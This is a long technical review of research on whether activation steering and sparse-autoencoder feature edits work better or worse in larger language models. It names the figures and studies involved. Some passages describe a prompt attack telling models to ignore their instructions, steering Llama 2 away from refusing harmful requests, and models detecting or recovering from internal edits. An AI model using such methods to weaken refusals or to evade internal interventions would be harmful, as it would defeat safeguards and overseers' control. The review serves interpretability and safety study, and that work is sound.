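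Suppressing a concept did not become easier either. With the vectors reversed, the score at the better layer fell from 1.205 in the 2B model to 1.100 in the 9B and 1.035 in the 12B. Edits did have one advantage over prompts in the larger models, which was that they held up better when users told the model to ignore its instructions. Under this attack, a system prompt that banned a behaviour scored 0.427 in the 12B model, while the steering vector scored 0.870. The attack worked better on larger models because they follow instructions better, including the attacker's. An edit to the residual stream does not depend on which instruction the model follows.

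The same comparison shows no consistent rise for SAE features. In the AxBench scores that Wu and colleagues cite, the score at the better layer rose from 0.177 in the 2B model to 0.191 in the 9B, while the score at the other layer fell from 0.151 to 0.140. AxBench did not select features by their effect on the output, so the low scores may hide a trend among the features that do steer well.

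## The case that larger models are harder to edit

Larger models usually have more layers, so more computation follows an edit made at the same relative depth. After an edit 40% of the way through the model, about 19 layers remain in Llama 2 7B and 48 in Llama 2 70B. Those layers may weaken the edit, or recompute the original answer from information the edit didn't change. Larger models are also better at recognising text that has gone off topic, so they may correct an edit's results while the edit is still in place. If either effect is strong, edits should work less well as models grow.

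### Refusal in three sizes of Llama 2

In *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025) steered the chat versions of Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using dense directions rather than SAE features. Each test question contained a harmful request and two possible replies, one refusing and one complying. At each layer, they computed a direction from the two kinds of reply. They then added or subtracted that direction at every token position, one layer at a time, and measured how much the probability of the refusing reply changed.

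The largest effect of steering shrank as the models grew. The effect peaked at a relative depth of about 0.4, close to the best depths that Tan and colleagues found for the 7B and 70B models. At every size, steering away from refusal had a larger effect than steering towards it. The team suggests that safety training had already pushed the models most of the way towards refusal, which left more room to steer them away from it. For example, if a model already chooses the refusing reply 90% of the time, steering can raise that rate by at most 10 percentage points but can lower it by up to 90.

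The team summarised the decline with a fitted curve, where y is the peak effect and x is the number of parameters in billions:

y = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42x)

| Model | Layers | Layers after a depth of 0.4 | Peak effect from the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 19 | 0.208 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 24 | 0.091 |
| Llama 2 70B | 80 | 48 | 0.081 |

About 92% of the fall comes between 7B and 13B. The curve has three adjustable numbers, and the team fitted it to three points. A curve of this form can pass exactly through any three points that fall more and more slowly, so a good fit is no evidence for it. It also fails outside the range of the data, giving an effect of 1.66 at 1B parameters, although a probability cannot change by more than 1. Above 13B the curve is nearly flat, so even if it were correct, it would not predict that models beyond 70B would be any harder to steer.

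The remaining evidence is a drop between two models, for one behaviour in one model family, and the team did not scale the steering strength to the length of the residual-stream vector. Ali and colleagues expect SAE features to follow the same trend because both kinds of edit act on the residual stream, but they did not test any. They also suggest that larger models might allow more precise edits, because the best layers for steering towards and away from refusal were two layers apart in the 7B model, one apart in the 13B and identical in the 70B.

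### Whether later layers drown out an edit

Ali and colleagues suspect that larger models "drown out" the steering vector because more computation follows it. They compare the vector to a single thought, which matters less in a longer train of thought.

Their own results do not fit a simple version of this explanation, in which every layer after the edit removes the same share of the effect. Going from 7B to 13B adds about 5 layers after the edit and more than halves the effect, but going from 13B to 70B adds 24 layers and barely changes it. If each layer removed enough to explain the first drop, the effect at 70B would be below 0.002 instead of 0.081.

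There is better evidence that later layers weaken some disturbances within a single model. In Llama 3.1 8B, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, added a dense direction v at an early layer and tracked how much of it was left:

remaining projection at layer n = (xₙ with the edit − xₙ without it) · v / ‖v‖

The projection decayed roughly exponentially over the following layers. But a shrinking projection can also mean that the layers have turned the change in a new direction. In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) steered Gemma 2 9B at layer 28 and examined the resulting change at layer 41. The change had a cosine similarity of only 0.44 with the original vector, but 0.85 with a fixed linear transformation of it. The edit was therefore still present, though projecting onto the original vector would mostly miss it. Rivera and Africa had fine-tuned this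 model to report steering, but a linear transformation worked nearly as well in the original model.

Larger models may also respond less to small edits. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took two unrelated prompts and replaced the vector after the first layer with a blend of the two prompts' vectors. As they moved the blend from one prompt to the other, the output hardly changed, then jumped, then hardly changed again. In the OLMo and Qwen2 families, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the jump was steeper in larger models.

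If steering works the same way, a weak edit would do less in a larger model because the output stays on the same side of the jump. An edit strong enough to cross the jump would do at least as much as in a smaller model. Larger models would then be harder to steer only at low strengths, and researchers who tested a single fixed strength could mistake this for a general loss of effect. The team saw similar regions in several other families, but not in Gemma, which much of the SAE evidence depends on.

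Later layers also seem to suppress feature directions slightly less than other directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated the vector at layer 2 towards a chosen direction until the vector near the output changed by a set amount. They did this in six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. If later layers responded only to the size of the disturbance, an equal mixture of two directions would need the same rotation as either direction alone. For dense concept directions, the mixture needed more. The team expressed the difference as an exponent p, which is 2 when no direction is special:

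push needed for an equal mixture / push needed for one direction = 2^(1/2 − 1/p)

This form of the equation assumes that the model is equally sensitive to both directions. The typical value of p was about 2.3, which means the mixture needed a push about 5% larger. SAE decoder directions, tested only in Gemma 2 9B, gave smaller values that were still above 2, and random directions gave about 2, so the effect is real but small. The paper cites earlier work showing that resistance to small disturbances grows with the number of layers between the disturbance and the measurement, as the drowning-out hypothesis requires, but it doesn't compare models by size.

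Some disturbances grow rather than shrink as they pass through the network. According to *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026), the disturbance caused by typos in a prompt builds up in late layers, more strongly in the larger Qwen2.5 and Llama models. This result concerns typos rather than steering vectors, but it shows that extra layers do not weaken every change.

### Recovery from steering in Llama 3.3 70B

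The main evidence with SAE features comes from *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. The researchers asked five models everyday questions, such as how to organise a closet, while adding the decoder direction of an unrelated feature at every generated token. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes began with an off-topic answer, wrote that it had made a mistake, and returned to the question while the steering was still on. In one case, the question was about calculating probability and the feature was for body positions. The model's first attempt discussed standing, sitting and lying down, and scored 0 out of 100. Its second attempt explained probability and scored 75, losing points partly for a stray reference to a law of optics.

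The same coefficient can ruin an answer with one feature and do nothing with another, so the team calibrated the strength for each feature separately. They searched for the strength at which the first attempt scored 30 out of 100 on average. They also left out features that were active in the model's normal answer and those with abstract labels, since it is hard to tell when an abstract feature has pulled an answer off topic. Another language model then divided each response into attempts, using explicit restart phrases as the boundaries, and scored every attempt. The headline measure is

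recovery rate = share of responses with a restart × share of those whose last attempt beats the first

In Llama 3.3 70B, 7.4% of responses contained a restart and about half of these improved, giving a recovery rate of 3.8%. The four smaller models restarted in at most 1.2% of responses, and all had recovery rates below 1%. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart. The effect does not depend on the SAE, since the 70B model also recovered in 3.6% of 278 responses when steered with dense directions made from Wikipedia article titles.

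These results don't show whether disrupting the 70B model takes stronger steering, because the team chose steering strengths that made every model do about equally badly at first, and then compared what happened next. Even in the 70B model, more than 92% of steered responses contained no restart.

### What triggers a restart

A model could restart because it detects something wrong in its internal state or because it reads its own off-topic text. To separate these explanations, the team took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic answers and had Llama 3.3 70B continue them without steering. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, so off-topic text alone can trigger a restart, and about 95% of the restarts improved the answer. With steering on, the model restarted in only 2% to 3% of responses to the same questions, and only about half of the restarts helped. The 70B model may recover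 more often than smaller ones mainly because it is better at detecting irrelevant answers. The team ran this control only on the 70B model, so the results do not show whether smaller models would restart less often on the same text.

The team then asked what keeps the answer on topic after a restart, while the steering continues. They compared three kinds of steered text from 447 cases of recovery. The continuation scored 8.7 with no helpful text before it, and 30.4 after a passage of ordinary on-topic text matched in length to the model's own correction. The text the model actually wrote after restarting scored 54.5. On-topic context thus accounts for roughly half of the improvement.

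The other half might reflect internal resistance to the steering, or the model's own correction might be a better context than a generic passage. Selection may also explain part of it, because the 447 cases were in the sample only if the answer had improved after the restart, while the team did not select the continuations of the matched text for quality.

An ablation gives more direct evidence that features inside the model contribute to recovery. The team found 26 features whose activations differed between answers paired with the right question and answers paired with the wrong one. Setting all 26 to zero during steering lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while first-attempt scores barely changed. Ablating random features that were active about as often and as strongly gave a rate of 4.2%, within the margin of error of the original.

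It is less clear what these features do. About half of them were more active when the answer was on topic, which does not fit the idea that they detect off-topic text. On 20 new questions, ablating the features that were more active off topic cut recovery from 5.0% to 3.3%, ablating the others cut it to 2.9%, and ablating all of them cut it only to 3.8%. Each rate comes from about 240 responses, so the four rates correspond to roughly 12, 8, 7 and 9 recoveries, too few to rank the groups. In the main experiment, almost three quarters of the recoveries remained after the ablation.

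Prompting had a much larger effect. An instruction to stop and get back on track after noticing a digression raised the 70B model's restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7% and its recovery rate from 3.8% to 14.8%. The share of restarts that helped stayed at about half. The instruction had less effect on smaller models, which could mean that they are worse at monitoring their answers or just that they follow instructions less well.

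Restarting does not require a large model, either. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction made it restart more often under steering, but its restarts were no more successful than before.

### Comparing the 70B model with the smaller ones

The five models differ in more than size, and the steering did not take place at the same depth in each.

| Model | SAE maker | Layer steered | Relative depth | Layers remaining | Recovery rate |
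|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Goodfire | 33 of 80 | 0.41 | 47 | 3.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Goodfire | 19 of 32 | 0.59 | 13 | Below 1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | Google DeepMind | 22 of 46 | 0.48 | 24 | Below 1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Google DeepMind | 26 of 42 | 0.62 | 16 | Below 1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Google DeepMind | 16 of 26 | 0.62 | 10 | Below 1% |

The 70B model had nearly twice as many layers left after the edit as any other model, partly because of its size and partly because the team steered it earlier. They chose layer 33 after seeing the results, and they suggest that an earlier edit leaves the model more computation to correct it. Without a test that steers the 8B model at the same relative depth, layer 13, the effect of parameter count cannot be separated from the effect of edit depth.

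Only one of the five models shows the effect clearly, and it also comes from a later release than the 8B Llama model. The Gemma SAEs came from base models, but the team used them to steer the instruction-tuned versions. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* states that the experiment cannot separate the effects of scale, architecture and training.

The measure counts only explicit corrections, so a smaller model that drifts back to the question without one is scored as never having recovered. The team tried a broader scoring method that also looked for gradual recovery, but dropped it after checking it against human ratings. Responses that averaged 8.2 out of 10 from the automatic judge got only 3.3 from a person.

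The results also depend on steering strength. When the team applied one strength to all features in the 70B model, recovery peaked at 1.0%, or two or three responses out of about 226. The peak came at a strength slightly below the calibrated average, and recovery was rarer with weaker or stronger steering. So with roughly chosen strengths, even the 70B model would look much like the small ones. Calibration was difficult because most answers were either on topic or completely derailed. If calibration was less accurate in the smaller models, their measured recovery rates could be too low.

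### Whether larger models detect steering

A model that could detect steering might be able to resist it. Several studies have tested for detection by steering models with dense directions and asking whether they notice an "injected thought". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that in the original experiment, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20% of trials, with almost no false alarms.

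Detection of steering shows no consistent trend with size in the open models. Rivera and Africa found that Qwen 2.5 detected steering in 0.6% of trials at 7B and 7.9% at 32B, while in Llama 3 the rate fell from 8.1% at 8B to 1.7% at 70B. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026), detection reached 53.9% at the best layer of Qwen3 235B, but 31.7% in the larger Llama 3.1 405B. When Qwen3 detected an injection but named the wrong concept, its guess was "apple" about three quarters of the time, which suggests that it often detected an edit without identifying what had been added.

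Training and prompting matter more than these differences in size. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* compared OLMo 3.1 32B at successive stages of training. The model could tell steered from unsteered trials only after preference training, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse responses. In Gemma 3 27B, removing a dense refusal direction raised detection of steering from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. The paper also describes an experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues in which giving a 32B Qwen model accurate information about how such detection might work raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%.

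Yes-or-no questions are unreliable in small models because steering can make "yes" more likely whatever the question. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) found in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* that steering an 8B Llama model raised the likelihood of "yes" equally for questions about injected thoughts and for questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater. They therefore steered one of five sentences and asked the model which one. At its best layer and strength, the 1B Llama model did no better than the 20% expected from guessing, while the 3B model reached about 65% and the 8B about 88%.

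This is the clearest size trend in the detection studies, but it counts against the drowning-out hypothesis. A model can name the right sentence only if the edit's effect persists through the later layers to the output, and the larger models were better at naming it.

Detection may also be less specific than it seems. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) includes trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported injections in these trials too. The models may be responding to anything unusual, which would fit the finding that off-topic text alone makes Llama 3.3 70B restart.

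Detecting an edit does not appear to help a model resist it. Rivera and Africa fine-tuned models to report steering, which raised their detection rate to as much as 95.5%, and then steered five of them towards wrong answers to factual questions. All five gave the intended wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than before the fine-tuning. One reason is that strong steering made the original models too incoherent to give the intended answer, while the fine-tuned models stayed fluent and gave it.

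In the same experiment, steering before fine-tuning produced the intended wrong answer in 24.2% of trials in Qwen 2.5 7B and 21.2% in the 32B model. The lower rate in the larger model fits the claim that larger models are harder to edit, but the gap is only three percentage points. It may not reflect resistance to steering at all, because at the highest steering strength 55% of the 32B model's responses were incoherent.

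### Large models that still respond

*VERS* (2026) suggests that the decline in Llama 2 is not general. It describes steering Qwen3 models to use fewer tokens when solving problems, an effect that did not fade as the models grew. The researchers took a direction from the 1.7B model, used fitted maps to convert it for the 8B, 30B and 235B models, and tuned its strength separately for each. It saved 30% to 35% of tokens in all three. Dense directions built inside the 8B and 30B models saved 26.7% and 25.9%, respectively. On a harder set of problems, steering reduced accuracy at every size.

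*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) likewise found significant steering effects in all five models it tested between 24 and 72 billion parameters, and no detectable trend among Qwen3 models up to 14B. In Billa's Pythia tests, which also used dense directions, the average effect was larger at 6.9B than at 160M.

The Qwen3 results do not directly contradict those for Llama 2, because the two studies measured different things. The Qwen3 study tuned the steering strength for each model, which shows how large an effect steering can achieve, even if a larger model needs a stronger push. Ali and colleagues took the vector's length from the prompts and never searched for the best strength, although they suggest scaling the vector up in larger models as a next step. Their result is therefore compatible with a 70B model responding just as fully to a stronger edit.

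## The case that trends with size come from the measurement

Billa measured a steering effect in Pythia that rose with model size, while Ali and colleagues measured one in Llama 2 that fell. Both studies used dense directions and left them at whatever length the prompts produced. If this method applies a stronger intervention to some models than to others, a trend with size may come from the strength of the intervention rather than from the models.

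*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, an August 2026 audit by Yuqi Wu, Shengming Zhao and Jie Chen, tests this possibility with dense directions in 17 models of 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. Its trend analysis uses only the five Qwen3 models from 0.6B to 14B, because models in the same family have fewer differences besides size.

### How the usual recipe produces a rise

To steer towards Paris, Wu, Zhao and Chen build a dense direction from a few sentences about the city and ten neutral ones. Their "default pipeline" adds this direction at one fixed layer with one fixed coefficient, and measures how much the probability of the target's first token rises. The measured effect grew steadily as model size increased from 0.6B to 14B parameters. They present this growth as something that default choices can produce, and don't claim to be refuting a published finding.

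The same coefficient can produce a larger edit, relative to the residual stream, in one model than in another, because the lengths of the direction and the residual-stream vector both vary between models. Across the Qwen3 models, the direction's length ranged from 0.12 to 0.27 times that of the residual-stream vector.

Suppose the residual-stream vector has length 100 in two models, and the Paris direction has length 12 in one and 27 in the other. A coefficient of 1 then changes the vector by 12% of its length in the first model and 27% in the second. Suppose also that in both models each 1% of change adds one percentage point to the probability of "Paris". The second model will look 2.25 times as steerable, although both respond identically to a change of the same relative size.

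This mismatch makes raw coefficients a poor basis for comparing models, but it does not fully explain the rise. The ratio went up and down with no clear relation to size, and a push that varies irregularly would not by itself produce a steady increase.

### Putting edits in the same units

The audit's correction is to scale the direction to length 1 and then multiply it by a chosen fraction of the residual-stream vector's length:

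d̂ = d / ‖d‖

h′ = h + c · ‖h‖ · d̂

Here h is the residual-stream vector, d is the direction, and c is the residual-norm fraction. With c = 0.2, the added vector has length 20 in both models of the example. To add a vector of the same length, the usual recipe would need a coefficient of 1.67 in the first model and 0.74 in the second.

Other researchers have adopted similar units. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses the same formula, on the grounds that one fixed coefficient would be negligible in some places and overwhelming in others. Raj divides by the average vector length at a layer instead of the length at each token. The two versions can give different results when a few tokens have extremely long vectors, because these raise the average, so the same fraction produces a larger push on the other tokens.

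Wu, Zhao and Chen acknowledge that an edit of the same relative length may disturb one model more than another. As a control, Raj measured how far each edit moved the model's predictions on 48 prompts about other behaviours, then scaled random directions until they moved those predictions by about the same amount. Raj used this method only to compare directions within a model, but it could also equalise edits across models.

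### Choosing the layer and strength on separate concepts

Even when edits are equally strong, a fixed layer may suit one model better than another. The audit therefore tests every combination of three depths (0.4, 0.6 and 0.8) and five strengths (from 0.25 to 4 times the length of the residual-stream vector) on each model. It divides 24 concepts into four groups of six. For each group, it selects the layer and strength with the largest average effect on the other three groups and uses them to score that group.

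Scoring on separate concepts matters because the best of 15 settings usually does well partly by chance. The audit found an example in one model, where single neurons chosen for responding to a concept separated it from other text by about 6 standard deviations on the data used to choose them, but by only about 2 on new data.

Raj also fixed each layer and strength before the final test. Over 109 edits, the average change in the target behaviour was almost the same on new data (0.124) as on the data used for selection (0.125). Limits on collateral effects held less reliably. When Raj allowed a loss of at most one percentage point on three ability benchmarks, only 9 of 24 edits both kept their effect and stayed within the limit on new questions. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 did.

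### Testing whether the direction matters

An edit can make "Paris" more likely without representing Paris. It may promote cities in general, or disturb the model so much that many unlikely words gain. The audit therefore pairs each concept with a control, such as Tokyo for Paris, and measures

effect = change in (log-probability of target words − log-probability of control words)

If steering raises the log-probability of the Paris words from −6 to −3 and of the Tokyo words from −6 to −5, the effect is 2. If it raises both to −3, the effect is zero.

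A concept passes if the Paris direction favours Paris over Tokyo, the Tokyo direction does the reverse, and random directions do neither. The audit compares these results with a null distribution of the scores that the same procedure gives for shuffled labels or invented concepts.

Comparing a steering direction only with random ones is too weak a test. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* steered two models towards a task with a dense direction, then tried other directions of the same length. In a Llama model, the intended direction had a normalised effect of 0.824, while four comparison directions had effects between −0.316 and 0.085. In a Qwen model, the intended direction scored 0.544 and a random one 0.175, but three non-random directions scored between 0.612 and 0.665, so the effect was not specific to the intended task.

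Raj found a similar difference between types of control. The edits beat nearly all random directions of equal length in 105 of 109 cases. When the control directions were instead built from the real examples with the positive and negative labels randomly swapped, the edits beat nearly all of them in only 79 cases.

### The corrected result

The table shows the Qwen3 results after normalisation. The fixed setting applies the edit two-thirds of the way through the model, at a strength equal to the length of the residual-stream vector.

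| Model | Concepts passing, fixed setting | Concepts passing, held-out setting | Average effect, held-out setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 50% | 71% | 9.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 88% | 100% | 17.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 25% | 79% | 6.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50% | 79% | 13.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 25% | 75% | 13.1 |

At the fixed setting, the largest model passed half as often as the smallest, which could be mistaken for a decline with size. Some of the irregularity probably comes from the small sample, because the percentages match a first round of tests that used only eight concepts. With held-out settings, the effect was significantly above zero in every model. Every model did best at a depth of 0.8, the deepest option on the grid, so the true optimum may be deeper.

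Wu, Zhao and Chen fitted a line to the effect against the logarithm of model size. The slope was +0.31 per doubling of parameters, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to +0.73. Over the roughly 4.5 doublings from 0.6B to 14B, that amounts to a rise of 1.4, with an interval from a fall of 0.5 to a rise of 3.3. The interval includes zero, so the data do not establish a trend. But they are also compatible with a rise of 3.3, which is more than a quarter of the average effect of about 12. The audit estimates that ruling out a slope of 0.3 would take three to four times as many concepts or models.

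Even this interval understates the uncertainty about the trend with size. The researchers computed it by resampling the concepts while keeping the same five models, so it shows how much the slope might change with other concepts, not with other models. The models are separate training runs, and models adjacent in size differ greatly, with effects of 17.2 at 1.7B and 6.9 at 4B. An ordinary regression on the five averages in the table gives almost the same slope, 0.30, but an interval from −3.7 to +4.3. With so few models and so much variation between them, even a steep trend in either direction could go unnoticed. The solution is to test more models rather than more concepts.

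Results outside this group do not establish whether the effect changes with size. Qwen3 32B had an effect of only 4.9, and including it would turn the slope negative, but the audit tested its largest models on a coarser grid and left them out of the trend. In Llama models, the effect was 11.0 at 1B, 13.1 at 3B and 11.0 at 8B. Differences between families were much larger. Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, had an effect of 29.4, over four times that of Qwen3 4B. The effect also depends on which concepts are tested. In Qwen3 8B it averaged 20.4 for objects and 7.5 for abstract ideas, so two studies with different concept lists could differ by more than any plausible effect of size.

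### Which correction removes the rise

Wu, Zhao and Chen conclude that the original rise depended on the combination of raw units, the first-token measure, and a fixed layer and strength, and that correcting any one of these removes it. In a factor decomposition, they used the target-versus-control measure throughout and separately varied the units (raw or normalised) and the setting (fixed or held-out). None of the four combinations had a significant trend. The slope was +0.22 (interval −0.02 to +0.62) with raw units and a fixed setting, and +0.31 (interval −2.87 to +4.05) with normalised units and a held-out setting.

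This supports only part of the conclusion. Because all four combinations use the new measure, they show that the trend loses significance when the measure changes. None keeps the first-token measure while correcting the units or the setting, so the experiment does not test whether either correction would be enough. Testing all three choices separately would take eight combinations.

"Removes" also overstates what happened to the slope. With raw units and a fixed setting, the interval only just includes zero. The two corrections raised the estimated slope and made the interval about 11 times as wide, so the trend became harder to detect but did not shrink. The researchers attribute the wide interval to using three test prompts per concept instead of six, but halving the number of prompts would normally widen an interval by a factor of at most about 1.4, and this one is eight times as wide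 as the interval in the main analysis.

The choice of measure could create a trend, because the same change in log-odds changes probability by different amounts depending on the starting probability. An edit that adds 2 to the log-odds of "Paris" raises its probability from 0.1% to 0.7% in one model, but from 5% to 28% in another. If larger models already give suitable words a higher probability, they will seem more steerable when the effect is measured in probability. Billa also measured changes in probability, so the choice of measure could explain some of the rise in Pythia. The audit shows how such trends can arise, but nobody has rerun the Pythia or Llama 2 experiments with its corrections, so it is not known whether these two trends arose that way.

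### Why a stronger edit can do less

With normalised units, the effect rose with strength, peaked at a low or intermediate strength and then fell, a pattern known as an inverted U. The peak came at different strengths in different models. If one model peaks at a strength of 0.5 and another at 2, and both reach the same maximum, the first will show the larger effect in a test at 0.5 and the second in a test at 2.

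The audit gives an example of what happens past the peak. Llama 3.1 8B was writing a short story about a woman looking out of a window. Adding the Paris direction with c = 0.2 gave the woman a view of a Parisian street and the Eiffel Tower. With c = 0.35, the text collapsed into repetitions of "Parisian".

Scores that combine several qualities also peak, because stronger steering improves one quality but eventually damages others. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), steering Qwen2.5 7B more strongly generally brought out the concept more but eventually damaged fluency and instruction-following, so the combined score was highest at moderate strengths. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) likewise finds that the intended effect and the side effects generally increase together.

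Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain why even the probability of a relevant word can rise and then fall. They analyse a simplified model in which the steered vector goes straight to the output. For each token, let M be its average log-probability after texts that express the concept, minus its average after texts that do not. With a dense direction built from those texts, steering at strength α gives

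probability at strength α = probability without steering · e^(αM) / total over all tokens

A token gains probability as long as its M is above the average M of the model's current predictions. Stronger steering shifts the predictions towards tokens with high M, which raises this average until it exceeds every token's M except the highest. The table shows an example with a vocabulary of three tokens.

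| Strength α | "the" (M = 0) | "France" (M = 1) | "Paris" (M = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| 1 | 71% | 17% | 12% |
| 2 | 35% | 23% | 42% |
| 3 | 9% | 15% | 76% |
| 4 | 1% | 7% | 92% |

"France" belongs to the concept, but its probability peaks near a strength of 2 and then drops as "Paris" takes over. The team tested eleven real language models and observed such peaks there too. They also proved that a transformer's output stops depending on the prompt at very high strengths, because the added direction makes up nearly all of the final vector by the time the model rescales it.

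The simplified model does not fully explain the audit's curves. In that model, the difference between the log-probabilities of two tokens changes linearly with strength, so the audit's measure would never turn downwards. The fall must come from parts of a real transformer that the simplified model leaves out, such as the layers after the edit.

The inverted U also raises a question about how the audit chose its strengths. It searched for the largest effect on the choice between target and control words and did not penalize incoherent text. The lowest strength on its grid was 0.25, and the Llama story had already collapsed at 0.35. The fluent range may differ in the Qwen3 models, but some of the selected edits could well have produced unusable text. The audit's null result therefore applies to how far an edit can shift a model's preference between words, not to whether larger models tolerate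 more steering before their text breaks down.

### The narrow range of an Eiffel Tower feature

*The Eiffel Tower Llama*, by David Louapre of Hugging Face, shows how narrow the useful range of coefficients can be for an SAE feature. Louapre found one clear feature for the tower at layer 15 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. He tested it on 50 prompts, adding its decoder direction at coefficients from 0 to about 14. A language model graded each answer from 0 to 2 on each of AxBench's three criteria.

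Below a coefficient of 5, the answers hardly changed. Between 5 and 10, the tower began to appear, while fluency and instruction-following dropped abruptly. Above 10, the model produced strings such as "E E E E" and stopped mentioning the tower. The best coefficient was 8.5. Residual-stream vectors at layer 15 have a length of about 15, so the useful range of 5 to 10 corresponds to residual-norm fractions of roughly 0.33 to 0.67, and the best coefficient corresponds to 0.57.

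The best strength also depended on the prompt. When asked who it was, the model described itself as a large metal structure at a coefficient of 8 and produced gibberish at 11. When asked for business ideas, it showed no obvious effect at 8 and clearly mentioned the tower at 11. Using one coefficient for all prompts is therefore a compromise, which averages can hide. On 400 prompts at a coefficient of 8.5, the average grades were 1.03 for mentioning the tower, 1.35 for following instructions and 0.78 for fluency. The harmonic mean of the three grades averaged 0.44, compared with 1.67 when the model was told to mention the tower.

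Part of the difficulty came from choices unrelated to the feature or its strength. Clamping the feature made the model mention the tower more often than adding a constant did, without making the text less fluent. Sampling less randomly and penalising repeated words then improved fluency. A comparison between model sizes would have to keep these choices the same, or a difference in sampling could look like a difference in steerability.

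### Applying the corrections to SAE features

The problem with units also affects SAE features, but it may bias the results in a different direction. SAE decoder directions usually have length 1, so only the length of the residual-stream vector varies. If this length grows with model size, a fixed coefficient pushes larger models less and makes them look harder to steer. The length also varies by layer. In Llama 3.1 8B it is roughly equal to the layer number, so a coefficient of 8.5 is 57% of the vector's length at layer 15 but about 34% at layer 25. Khan and colleagues, who used one grid of coefficients throughout, recommend that future work calibrate the coefficients for each layer.

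SAE studies also use their own units. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) searches over multiples of each feature's largest natural activation. These multiples do not transfer well either. Claude 3 Sonnet still wrote readable text with its Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest activation. Louapre steered with an Eiffel Tower feature whose highest activation was 4.77, and found that coefficients above 20 almost always produced gibberish and that the best one was only 1.8 times the highest activation. Ten times the highest activation would have been more than three times the length of the residual-stream vector at that layer. The difference could mean that Claude tolerates stronger edits, or that the bridge feature's highest activation was small compared with the residual-stream vectors at its layer.

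Teams also prepare their SAEs differently, which affects the scale of the coefficients. Morise used coefficients from −180 to 300 in Gemma 2 9B, a wider range than in Llama 3.1 8B, but warns that the two scales are not directly comparable because the SAEs normalise activations differently. Measuring every edit by the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream would remove this difference.

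Ablation has no coefficient to normalise, and it may remove a large share of the activation vector in one model and a small share in another. Researchers could report the share each ablation removed, but they could not make the shares equal without turning the ablation into a different edit.

Held-out selection carries over more easily, but it has to cover the choice of feature as well as the layer and strength. A suitable control would be a feature for a closely related concept that changes the residual stream by the same amount.

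The audit, Raj's experiments and the theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues all concern dense directions, so none of them shows whether a size trend in SAE steering would remain after these corrections. The models and SAEs needed to test this exist. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) includes feature-steering experiments on all five Gemma 3 models, from 270M to 27B, and that range would suit a comparison with normalised strengths and held-out settings.

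## Whether features are better separated in larger models

Experiments on steering strength do not show whether larger models have better-separated features, because an edit that works at low strength can still change several things at once. Separation has its own measures, but they apply to SAE features rather than dense directions, and a feature can score highly on most of them for reasons unrelated to separation.

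### How researchers measure separation

The most common measure is an automated explanation score, which tests how well a language model, acting as judge, can use a feature's written description to predict where the feature will be active. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for SAEs, shows the judge 14 passages per feature. Ten are random, and the feature is active on the other four. The score is the share of correct predictions, so a judge that always answered "inactive" would score about 71% for a rare feature.

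A description of a feature can also score well while being too broad. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, cite a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which a description covering every use of "stop" got a high score. They warn that this problem gets worse in larger dictionaries, whose features are more specific.

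Selectivity compares a feature's activations on texts about its concept with those on other texts. Cohen's d is a common version:

d = (mean on target texts − mean on other texts) / standard deviation within the groups

A feature that averages 6 on French text and 1 on other text, with a standard deviation of 1, has a d of 5. This value depends on which other texts are used for comparison. A feature for accented letters would look like a French feature if all the other texts were English, but not if some were Spanish.

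Neither measure shows whether one feature covers the whole concept. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary divides a concept among several narrower features. In feature absorption, a specific feature takes over some of a general feature's cases. A feature for words starting with S might be active on 95% of such words and silent on "snake", because a snake feature already supplies that information. Karvonen and colleagues find the direction in the residual stream that best identifies each first letter, and add up what the features contribute along it:

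absorption = contribution of other features / (contribution of main features + contribution of other features)

If the S feature contributes 1 on a token and the snake feature contributes 3, absorption is 0.75. Ablating the S feature would leave three quarters of the SAE's information about the letter in place.

RAVEL, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses edits to test how well features are separated. One task is to make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. In the version for SAEs, researchers encode "Paris" and "Tokyo", use a trained mask to select which of Tokyo's feature activations to copy into Paris, and let the model complete sentences about the city.

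RAVEL score = (success at changing the target attribute + success at preserving the others) / 2

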